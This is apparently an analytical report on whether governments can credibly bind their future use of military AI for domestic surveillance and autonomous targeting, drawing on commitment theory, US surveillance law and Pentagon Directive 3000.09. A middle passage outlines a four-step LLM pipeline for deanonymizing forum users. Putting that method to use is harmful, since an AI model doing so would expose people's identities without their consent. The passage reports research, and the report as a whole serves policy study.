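# How governments can credibly bind their own future use of military AI

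## Why a state's promise to limit itself is hard to believe

Governments that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces and intelligence agencies often promise not to use it in certain ways. The test cases here are domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting, both of which figured in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In domestic surveillance by AI, military or intelligence agencies use AI to collect, combine or search data about people inside the country. In autonomous targeting, a weapon system selects and engages targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. A government can write its promise into an internal directive, a statute, a treaty or a supplier's contract, but in most of these forms it keeps a large say in what the promise means and whether anyone has broken it.

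A promise is a credible commitment when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than it helped. A government's sincerity is not enough to make its promise credible, a difficulty known as the commitment problem. Officials who sincerely agree to a limit may later face a war in which it no longer suits them, or they may lose an election to successors who never wanted it.

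The best-known formal statement of this problem comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for its current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

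Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will build no dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents create the same problem. The government promises a monopoly to encourage invention, but once the invention exists, society does better if everyone can copy it.

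The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the choices private people make, and S the social benefit that results. People choose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, and the government picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

where X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give people's choices in each period. The plan that would have been best from the start sets a longer sum to zero. It contains the same two terms and one more:

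∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The extra term is the effect that expecting the later policy had on what people did earlier. A government choosing in the second period has no reason to count it, because no mechanism makes later policymakers care how expectations of their conduct shaped earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future.

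Military AI fits this pattern well. Suppose a government promises never to use AI to search data about its own people. Because of that promise, a company sells it a model, engineers agree to work on the system, and voters tolerate the purchase. Once the agency has both the model and the data, those decisions have already been made and a search takes little effort. With autonomous targeting, a rival state may have made the earlier decision, holding back its own weapons because it believed the promise. Kydland and Prescott's result holds even when everyone shares a fixed goal, and elections change a government's goals, which makes its promises even harder to believe.

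Economists proposed replacing discretion with rules, which make policymakers' pronouncements credible, as the St. Louis Fed explains in *Rules vs. Discretion*. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the flood-plain problem because the government has authority over builders and can enforce it. A law that binds the government is different because no similar authority stands above the government to enforce it.

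### One government in four roles

For a rule to work, someone must write it, interpret it where it is unclear, judge whether a person has broken it, and enforce the judgment. A private citizen normally does none of this for the rules that apply to him. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) describes the familiar arrangement, in which a legislature makes the law, courts settle its meaning in particular cases, and an executive with a monopoly on legitimate force coerces those who disobey.

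When a state limits itself, the party that the rule is meant to restrain also interprets the rule, judges compliance, decides on penalties, and can repeal it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." A defense ministry might, for example, order its units to keep people in charge of every decision to fire. The ministry's lawyers would decide what "in charge" means, and its own investigators, working from classified records, would decide whether a unit complied. The minister would decide whether to punish anyone and could withdraw the order if it became a nuisance. The order could end up meaning very little even if everyone acted in good faith.

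Goldsmith and Levinson argue that constitutions and independent courts do less to bind a modern state than lawyers suppose. Skeptics have long doubted international law because no authority above states can compel them to obey, and Goldsmith and Levinson point out that constitutional law has the same gap. A court is part of the government, with no army or budget of its own to use against the rest of it. When a president obeys a judgment, the reason must be something other than force from above.

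The American record they assemble is mixed at best. The Supreme Court has seldom opposed the united preferences of a national majority, and when it did so over the New Deal, the backlash nearly destroyed it. Prayer continued in some public schools long after the Court prohibited it. The justices are cautious where elected officials have strong preferences, and Goldsmith and Levinson name foreign affairs as one such area. This is discouraging for limits on military AI, most of which fall in or near foreign affairs.

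Goldsmith and Levinson also warn against reading too much into compliance. They write that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening." Realist scholars of international relations make the same point about treaties, noting that many states that ratified the ban on landmines had no interest in landmines. Similarly, a state gives up little by promising not to field an autonomous weapon that does not yet work well. Even if it kept that promise for ten years, this would be little evidence that it would keep it once the weapon worked.

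Still, some constitutional limits hold even when those they bind have reason to break them. Populous American states accept equal representation for small ones in the Senate, and popular presidents leave office after their second term. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell added that presidents do not jail all their opponents or rule by decree, and asked why not. Goldsmith and Levinson survey possible explanations but take no position on how well any of them works. Their argument rules out an enforcer above the state, but it does not show that states cannot keep promises.

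### Why some commitments hold anyway

*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) starts from James Madison's fear that written limits on government would turn out to be "parchment barriers". Madison expected that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a court. He proposed instead to give decisions to people who would want to protect the right.

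Levinson identifies two conditions for this strategy. Incentive compatibility requires that the decision-makers' interests line up with the commitment. Institutional stability requires that opponents of the commitment cannot simply take the decision away from them. Madison explained neither very well, and Levinson thinks modern social scientists have been almost as careless about stability.

His examples show why both are necessary. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast famously argued that the English Crown borrowed on better terms after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because Parliament now controlled its finances and independent judges could protect property. Giving up the power to default at will let the government raise more money. But Levinson notes that it is not obvious why Parliament would side with creditors, and later research found that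 its reliability depended on which political groups held the majority. In the United States, stability failed when the Federalist Party, as it was losing power, tried to entrench itself in the courts. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

Levinson's explanations for why an arrangement survives once powerful people want to end it include coordination and reciprocity. In coordination, the losers of an election accept the result when the alternative is civil war. In reciprocity, which reputation helps sustain, a party in power restrains itself because it expects to be out of power one day and wants the same treatment. Reciprocity can work only if the gains from cooperation are large, the parties care about the future, the relationship has no fixed end, and everyone can tell what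 counts as cheating. Domestic surveillance meets some of these conditions, since the governing party could later become a target, but secrecy makes cheating much harder to recognize. Many of the people whom limits on autonomous targeting would protect are foreigners with no vote, so reciprocity there has to be between states.

Arrangements also gain supporters once they are in place. Parties and lobby groups put effort into learning to work within a system and then resist changes that would waste that effort. Some policies also give the people who benefit both a reason and the means to defend them, as the US tax deduction for mortgage interest did for homeowners. A ban on searching people's data looks weak by this measure, because most of the people it spares from a search will never know it, while the agencies and contractors that would gain from lifting the ban know that they would.

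Levinson also argues, tentatively, that decision-making institutions outlast particular policies. A court or legislature makes many decisions that nobody can fully predict, so those who lose one dispute have reason to keep the institution because they may win the next. Opponents of a single ban have no such reason to keep it. If he is right, a body with general authority over military AI should be harder to abolish than a one-line prohibition. However, such a body might one day permit what the prohibition would have ruled out.

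In his later book, *Law for Leviathan*, Levinson (2024) insists that the state is a peculiar legal subject that calls for different models of behavior than ordinary people do. This qualifies Hobbes's point, because a state consists of many offices. The more the four roles are divided among people with different interests, the less accurately "bound to himselfe onely" describes the state.

### Three ways out, and a simple test

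A government that wants to escape its own limit can repeal it openly, reinterpret it, or breach it in secret.

How hard a commitment is to repeal depends on veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. In Levinson's rough ranking for the United States, a president alone can revoke an executive order, changing a statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, and a constitutional amendment needs far broader agreement. American statutes are harder to change than British ones because Britain's parliamentary system lacks the same obstacles.

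Veto players are much less able to prevent reinterpretation, because it leaves the text unchanged. Levinson observes that the president has grown more dominant in foreign affairs without any change to the Constitution's text. He also imagines a president who, after a series of terrorist attacks, orders detentions that neither the Constitution nor Congress has authorized, while most officials, judges and voters go along. Whether this is called a violation or an informal amendment, the old limit no longer constrains anyone.

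Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from secretly breaking an agreement unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, finds that this problem persisted after the Cold War. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Countries tend not to help punish breaches that do not threaten them. Foreign governments will probably do even less when a state breaks its promise by spying on its own population.

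The following test, invented for this report as an illustration, compares the three ways out. Let G be what the government gains by escaping the limit, R what it loses by open repeal and I what it loses by reinterpretation. For secret breach, let p be the chance that someone sees it, q the chance that someone then responds, and L the loss that the response imposes. The expected loss from secret breach is p × q × L. Because a government needs only one way out, the limit holds only if G is smaller than each of R, I and p × q × L.

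| Situation | G | R | I | p × q × L | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach is hard to see | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 | Fails: secret breach pays |
| Better monitoring | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 | Holds |
| Emergency, same monitoring | 18 | 25 | 15 | 20 | Fails: reinterpretation pays |

In the opening case, the limit does not deter a secret breach, because the government would gain 10 and expect to lose only 2.5. The limit looks strong from outside because the government would lose 25 (R) by repealing it openly. Doubling R to 50 would not help, since a government that breaches the limit secretly avoids that loss. Raising the chance of exposure from 5 to 40 percent would deter the breach. With q and L as given, the break-even point is 20 percent.

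In the emergency, the gain rises to 18. That is still less than the state would lose through a secret breach or repeal, but more than the 15 it would lose by adopting a new legal reading. More monitoring would not help here, but giving the power of interpretation to someone independent might, if it raised the loss from reinterpretation (I) above 18.

Changing q illustrates Iklé's point. If the chance of exposure is 40 percent but the chance that anyone responds is only one in ten, the expected loss from a secret breach is 4, less than the original gain of 10. Iklé also distinguished responses that merely restore the earlier military balance from responses that go further and punish. He summarized how the cheater sees the first kind as "Heads you lose, tails we're even." Such a response only takes back what the cheater won, so L equals G. Because p × q × G is smaller than G whenever detection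 or response is less than certain, cheating then yields a net gain on average.

The test treats the quantities as independent, but they probably are not. The same emergency that raises G is likely to make the public more forgiving, which lowers the other numbers. If it halved q in the last row of the table, a secret breach would lose the government 10 and gain it 18, giving it two ways to escape the limit instead of one. Outsiders also have to guess all of these values, especially G, because they seldom know how useful a secret capability is, so a limit that would hold may still fail to convince anyone.

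The test also leaves out habit, legal culture and sincere belief, which can make a state more likely to keep its promise. Levinson describes arrangements so familiar that officials no longer experience them as constraints, or even as choices. Goldsmith and Levinson discuss the possibility that law changes what officials want, as well as what they can get away with. A military lawyer who refuses to approve a search because she thinks it wrong is not comparing 18 with 15. In long-established areas of law, such motives may restrain officials more than any penalty does. How much they can restrain the use of AI is harder to guess, since the rules are new and few officials have spent a career under them. Finally, the test assumes that the government already has the forbidden capability; a state that lacks it faces a different calculation.

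A government's gains and losses also do not all fall on the same person. Levinson objects to Madison that institutions act through officials, whose own interests need not match those of their office. A minister may get the credit for a successful operation, while the loss of foreign cooperation falls on a successor ten years later. L is then close to zero for that minister, however large it is for the country.

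### The case against binding

All of this assumes that a government should be able to bind its successors, and there are serious reasons to doubt that. Jefferson made the classic objection in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but cannot burden it for the next. By the law of nature, generations relate to each other as independent nations do. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time.

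Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike, but he thought this power was no substitute for having laws expire. He argued that factions capture assemblies, representation is unequal, and various checks impede every proposal, so a law can survive long after the majority has stopped wanting it. These checks, which Jefferson saw as a defect of government, are the veto players that make a state's promise credible to outsiders.

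*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply that the living also inherit improvements, which "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". On that view, a government that enjoys the benefits of an earlier promise, such as foreign cooperation or public trust, owes something in return. Levinson is impatient with the whole debate. Legislatures constantly entrench their choices by creating interest groups that will defend them, so it is hard to see why doing the same by formal rule should be uniquely undemocratic.

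The practical version of the objection seems to me stronger than the philosophical one.

The people who write a limit today know less than the people who will live under it. A rival may deploy weapons that react faster than any human operator, or machines may become better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, and a rule against autonomous targeting would then lead to more deaths. Levinson notes that the case for commitment depends either on the earlier decision being better than the later one or on change itself being burdensome. Military AI is changing too quickly for anyone to be confident that the earlier decision will be better.

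The democratic objection has less force against limits on surveillance than against limits on weapons. A government that can search everyone's data can use it against the opposition and prevent the next majority from forming, so limiting that power protects the later voters whose freedom concerned Jefferson. Jefferson did not object to dividing power. In the same letter, he praised the new US Constitution for moving the decision to go to war from the executive to the legislature, "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay."

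## What limits on AI surveillance and autonomous targeting would have to stop

An analyst's database search and a missile strike on a building differ greatly in how much a government gains by evading a limit and how likely anyone is to notice.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The surveillance dispute was about commercial bulk data on Americans, meaning the records that data brokers sell. According to New York Times reporting summarized by The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude on this data, but agreed to let the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, use it on classified material from foreign intelligence surveillance.

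### From scattered records to a profile

A great deal of personal data is for sale. A declassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists credit histories, insurance claims, incomes and purchase histories among the data on offer, as quoted in Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes purchases by the US military. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day, some of which show what individuals read online.

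Brokers often remove names from phone location data, but this gives people limited protection. A phone that is at one address at night and another during working hours usually belongs to the only person who lives at the first and works at the second. Older software linked datasets through a shared identifier, such as a telephone number. Analysts can also link camera footage and card payments to a phone by comparing their times and places with the phone's movements. Text without an identifier, such as a forum post under a pseudonym, mostly stayed out of a person's profile unless an investigator spent hours on it.

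Language models can now do that investigator's work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

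For larger pools of people they built a process with four steps:

1. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as occupation, interests and writing style.
2. A search compares those details with a large set of candidate profiles and returns the closest.
3. A model reasons through the shortlist and picks the likeliest match.
4. A confidence score decides whether the system makes a guess at all.

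At a threshold where 99 percent of guesses were right, the process found 45.1 percent of the LinkedIn matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. These users had never hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent also appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before release.

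Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, but that AI has lowered the cost. At their prices, a million attempts would cost between $1 million and $4 million. If a human investigator needed four hours for each attempt, a million would occupy about 2,000 people for a year.

That shortage of people used to limit surveillance without any law. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA gives the example of an NSA linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such linguists are so rare that the agency would save them for its most important targets. Software that handles every dialect at once removes the need to choose among targets, so this protection can disappear without anyone repealing or reinterpreting a law.

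An analyst can also use a model to search a dataset for people with a particular trait, such as being likely to attend a protest against immigration enforcement or to organize an anti-abortion rally. The analyst doesn't need to start with a suspect or a keyword, because models can infer political views from text that never states them.

Searching a whole population for people planning violence will also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning violence, and that a model flags 99 percent of them but also one in every 1,000 other people. It would flag about 2,970 planners and 300,000 innocent people. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one, and that a person on a watchlist has almost no way to challenge it.

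### What American law forbids and permits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. To wiretap a particular American at home, the government generally needs a court's permission, from an ordinary court in a criminal case or a special one in an intelligence case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police also need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location records.

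On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained Google's records of phones within 150 meters of a credit union while investigating a robbery. The Court held that it was a search even though the records covered only a short time and were stored on a company's servers.

In both cases the government had compelled a company to produce the data. Agencies maintain that they need no warrant when they buy it. Some of the wording in *Chatrie* favors their position, since the Court describes police as intruding on privacy when they "demand the information". But the Court also reasoned that people do not surrender their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones, and it is hard to see why paying for the data would change that. Unless a court rejects the agencies' reading, they can keep buying data without a warrant.

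US intelligence agencies benefit from their own definitions of "publicly available" information. The CIA's definition covers anything the public can subscribe to or buy, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Pentagon's intelligence units also include information generally available within a military community but closed to civilians.

An advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) found that intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). ODNI's 2024 framework for such data acknowledged that records which seem harmless on their own can threaten privacy once agencies combine them using better analytic tools, as Nextgov's *Spy agencies must craft safeguards for using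 sensitive commercial data, ODNI says* (2024) reported. The framework lets each agency decide whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. The Record reported that Lindsay Rodman, a Pentagon lawyer, told an audience that a warrant rule for purchases would create "serious obstacles".

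Agencies also acquire Americans' messages through "incidental" collection. When the NSA targets a foreigner abroad, it also collects what Americans write to that person. Section 702, which authorizes much of this surveillance, requires no warrant. Pentagon rules from 2016 set a five-year limit on keeping such information about people believed to be in the United States, according to The Washington Times (2016). The government does not count any of this as domestic surveillance. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models weaken the rules protecting these Americans.

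Much therefore depends on how a rule's terms are defined. A Defense Intelligence Agency handbook published by The Intercept (2014) warned analysts that the ordinary meanings of words such as "collection" could mislead them when reading the Pentagon's surveillance rules. Under the old rules, the Pentagon had not "collected" information until an official accepted it for use. The Department of Defense (2016) changed the definition so that information counts as collected on receipt, and the protections apply from then on. An agency that controls the definitions can thus tighten or loosen a rule on its own.

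The meanings of "mass" and "domestic" surveillance remain in dispute. If an agency buys data on millions of people, this might count as mass surveillance as soon as it acquires the data, only when it runs a model over all of it, or never, if analysts open only a few files. It is also unclear whether surveillance is still "domestic" once an agency finds a foreign connection. Just Security argues that the Trump administration has made such connections easier to find by designating foreign groups as terrorist organizations, which gives agencies an opportunity to investigate Americans with even remote links to those groups.

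Pentagon officials say existing law is enough. According to Fortune (2026), chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department had sufficient policy and that its quarrel with Anthropic was more about personalities and politics. Loren Voss, a former military intelligence officer, notes in *Is the Pentagon allowed to surveil Americans with AI?* (2026) that the military may collect information on Americans only for specific missions, such as finding someone who works for a foreign power.

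In the same article, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein replies that much of what ordinary people would call surveillance does not legally count as surveillance. Public posts, camera footage and purchased records fall outside the legal definition, and an agency that obtained them lawfully can feed them to a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass surveillance by AI is legal only to the extent that the law has not caught up.

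The two sides disagree more about what counts as mass surveillance than about what the law permits. Parnell's denial and the reported request to analyze bulk commercial data are consistent only if analyzing purchased records is not mass surveillance. The law stops the Pentagon from tapping an American's phone at will, but it does much less to stop the Pentagon from buying, combining and searching records about the same person, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument. The Pentagon could therefore keep a promise not to conduct "mass domestic surveillance" while still doing what most people would expect that promise to prevent.

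### From detection to engagement

An attack passes through several stages, and software can take over some or all of the work at each one.

| Stage | What software can do | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find vehicles, people or buildings in video, images and signals | What to search for, and where |
| Identification | Label the object and locate it | Whether other evidence supports the label |
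| Prioritization | Rank the possible targets | Which to move up, move down or remove |
| Approval | Assess whether a strike would be legal | Whether to attack |
| Engagement | Guide the weapon, or choose the moment to fire | Whether to release the weapon or call it off |

In autonomous targeting, the person who activates the weapon may choose the area, the time and the type of target, but not the particular object it attacks. Missile defenses on navy ships already work like this in some cases, with little controversy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires people to exercise a stated degree of judgment over the use of force. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough to satisfy this human judgment requirement.

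In most American uses on public record, AI handles the earlier stages and a person still approves the strike. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets with AI, reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

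By 2026 such tools were routine. Lyngaas reported for CNN that the US military used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, and that Claude and software from the data company Palantir flagged potential targets for commanders. The military reportedly also used AI to rank targets and evaluate whether striking them would be legal. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, confirmed the use of AI but said humans make the final targeting decisions, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*.

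Cooper's statement may well be true, but it may reveal little about how much judgment those humans exercised. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to a separate analysis of civilian protection in Just Security. One reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds per target, while fifty reviewers on twelve-hour shifts would have had 36 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before. The total therefore does not prove that approval was a formality, but each target got less attention than before unless total review hours also rose tenfold.

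Even with enough time, a reviewer sees the targets that the software selected, often with the software's explanation of why they matter, but seldom sees what it overlooked. In Barisha a commander made the decision, but about a vehicle that Maven had flagged. According to Pentagon figures from 2024 reported by Air Force Times, Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Newer systems are probably more accurate, but a reviewer who approves everything the software selects does not make the results any more accurate. Media investigations found that Israeli analysts under intense pressure to approve targets in Gaza quickly did not sufficiently corroborate the ones AI had recommended.

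Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CEPA's Rostoum expects the human role to shrink from judgment to oversight, and then to handling exceptions. A ban on autonomous targeting would not prevent this, because a person who presses "approve" every minute still makes a further decision after the system is activated. To show that human approval is a real check, a military would need to disclose how long reviewers spend on each target, what independent evidence they see, and how often they reject a target.

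### How a breach would come to light

The public cannot see a forbidden database search. The person whose records an analyst searches does not find out, and if the search later leads to extra questioning at the border, no one has to explain why. The main record is likely to be a log inside the agency, and even an accurate log may show who ran a query but not whether the reason was counterintelligence or politics. Agencies that did not know how much commercial data they held could hardly have reported its misuse.

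Discovery can therefore take years. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a surveillance statute, as Tech Policy Press notes, and the public learned of it when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. A leak requires someone who knows about the program, and AI reduces the number of people a program needs. During the Vietnam War, the Army's Continental US Intelligence program kept files on at least 100,000 Americans and used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and antiwar groups, any of whom could have exposed the program. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, 100,000 attempts to identify someone would cost at most $400,000, and a small office could run them.

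People near an airstrike know it happened, but they cannot see how the military chose the target. Barakat described the Barisha attack to the American broadcaster NPR, but Maven's part in it became public only in 2026, seven years later, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

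The 2026 bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 175 people, most of them children. Within weeks, the press reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that US forces were responsible. Common Dreams reported that members of Congress still had to write to the defense secretary to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked. No public evidence establishes that AI caused the error. Later reporting suggested that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which would make it a human failure.

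Outsiders are likely to see the harm from autonomous targeting, but violations of a rule about human control may be almost as hard for them to detect as violations of surveillance limits. Wreckage would not normally show whether an operator had approved the shot. Software logs and sensor video might show this to the second, but the military holds them.

The victims also differ in what they know and what they can do about it. Barakat knew what had happened to him, but he was a foreigner asking the force that had hit him to admit it. An American whose records an agency searched has a vote, a representative and access to courts, but probably doesn't know about the search. Even people who suspect surveillance may fail in court. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, notes that courts have denied standing, the legal right to bring a case, to people challenging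 the president's claimed powers over foreign intelligence surveillance.

### What a government would gain

The gain from autonomous targeting comes mainly in war and depends on what the enemy does. If one side's weapons react faster because they no longer wait for human approval, the other side loses more by continuing to wait. Each side can foresee this, so each has reason to prepare for the other's breach even while both are complying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing in the spring of 2026 that the United States has to "stay ahead" in AI, and he named targeting cycles among the uses (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Ukraine's drone war has added to the pressure, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026.

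The size of the current gain is less clear. A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable to power them, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Governments will be more tempted to field these weapons as they improve.

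Surveillance is useful in peacetime too. Some uses are legitimate, such as tracking a foreign spy, whose movements may well appear in a data broker's records. But a government can use the same search to learn which of its opponents are organizing, who pays them and whom they meet. The politicians in office benefit personally from this, even if there is no war and no rival has cheated first, and they benefit most when they fear losing power. Just Security considers the danger real in the United States, citing the Trump administration's stated intention to use government powers against its opponents and its deployment of more than 8,000 troops to six American cities in 2025.

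Governments could also use autonomous weapons against their own citizens. *All Lawful Use* observes that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters, and that fear of refusal restrains leaders who would otherwise give the order. Machines that obey automatically would remove that restraint. A government with both AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could use the surveillance to find a protest's organizers and the weapons to avoid depending on soldiers' consent. It would gain most from breaking its promises to limit these technologies when voters, courts and the army were least able to punish it.

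## Directives and legal opinions the executive gives itself

A president can issue an internal rule, and usually withdraw it, without asking Congress. Posner and Vermeule (2007) explain in *The Credible Executive* that a president might still want to be bound by such a rule because good intentions are hard to prove.

### A limit as a signal

Voters want to give broad powers to a president who will use them for the public good, but not to one who will use them against opponents. They can't easily tell which they have, because a power-hungry president can make the same speeches as an honest one. If they withhold the powers to be safe, an honest president loses authority that voters wanted him to have. He may win it back by accepting a limit that would hurt a dishonest president more than it hurts him.

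Let T be what a president gains from the public's trust, h what the limit costs an honest president, and d what it costs a dishonest one. The limit works as a signal if

h < T < d.

If a dishonest president can easily evade the limit, d drops below T. Both kinds of president then accept the limit, so voters can't use that acceptance to tell which kind they have.

Posner and Vermeule illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush could have appointed a commission to examine the evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He would have kept the legal power to invade anyway, but breaking the promise would have done him serious political damage. A president with some other motive for the war would have avoided making the promise.

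The table lists their main devices. The last column adds illustrations for military AI that are not theirs.

| Device | Why it makes a president more believable | A version for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Overruling it is politically expensive | Outsiders review each autonomous weapon before the military fields it |
| Appointments from the other party | A potential whistleblower sees the secret information | An opposition figure audits AI searches |
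| Policy against the president's own leanings | Voters infer that he must have strong reasons | A hawkish president restricts autonomous weapons |
| Transparency | Officials can't state improper motives in public | Agencies publish their legal opinions on AI surveillance |
| Joint action with other countries | Foreign governments don't share his private agenda | Allies must agree before he uses a weapon |
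| Legal liability | Violations cost money, whatever the excuse | People can claim damages for forbidden searches |

The liability device was a response to public doubt about President Bush's claim that an NSA surveillance program covered only communications with someone overseas. Posner and Vermeule suggested damages for anyone who could show, without proving carelessness, that the agency had examined a purely domestic call. They doubted that a president could arrange this without a statute, or that payments from the treasury would change officials' behavior. A person would also have to find out about the search before claiming damages.

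All these devices require the executive to give up some control in exchange for credibility. A commission that can block a bad plan can also block a good one, and publishing a rule may help an enemy. A president who refuses a limit may therefore have bad intentions, or may believe in good faith that the drawbacks are too great, so voters learn less from a refusal than from an acceptance. Posner and Vermeule also concede that a far-sighted dictator might accept limits now to gain more power later.

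Posner and Vermeule ask how a well-meaning president can win trust, which is a narrower question than how to bind a government. They say they are not trying to stop a bad president from abusing power. People can learn little about the next president's character from a signal about the current one's. An executive order does bind the president while it is in force, and courts may enforce it, but he can repeal it whenever he is willing to accept the political consequences. Posner and Vermeule compare the president to a dieter who tells his friends he has given up dessert, which works only if they are watching and would think less of him for eating it.

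### Directive 3000.09, part by part

The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The new directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate", so a commander's broad choice of area and time may satisfy the requirement.

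The directive bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when it came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It sets conditions for building one. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that:

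- the weapon allows the required human judgment;
- it finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks for more instructions;
- its testing covers realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. The written procedure is demanding, but everyone who carries it out works for the Pentagon. The working group that supports the reviewers consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel, so it isn't the independent commission that Posner and Vermeule had in mind.

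Several kinds of system do not need the senior review. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. Their software may find, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator selects the target. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons.

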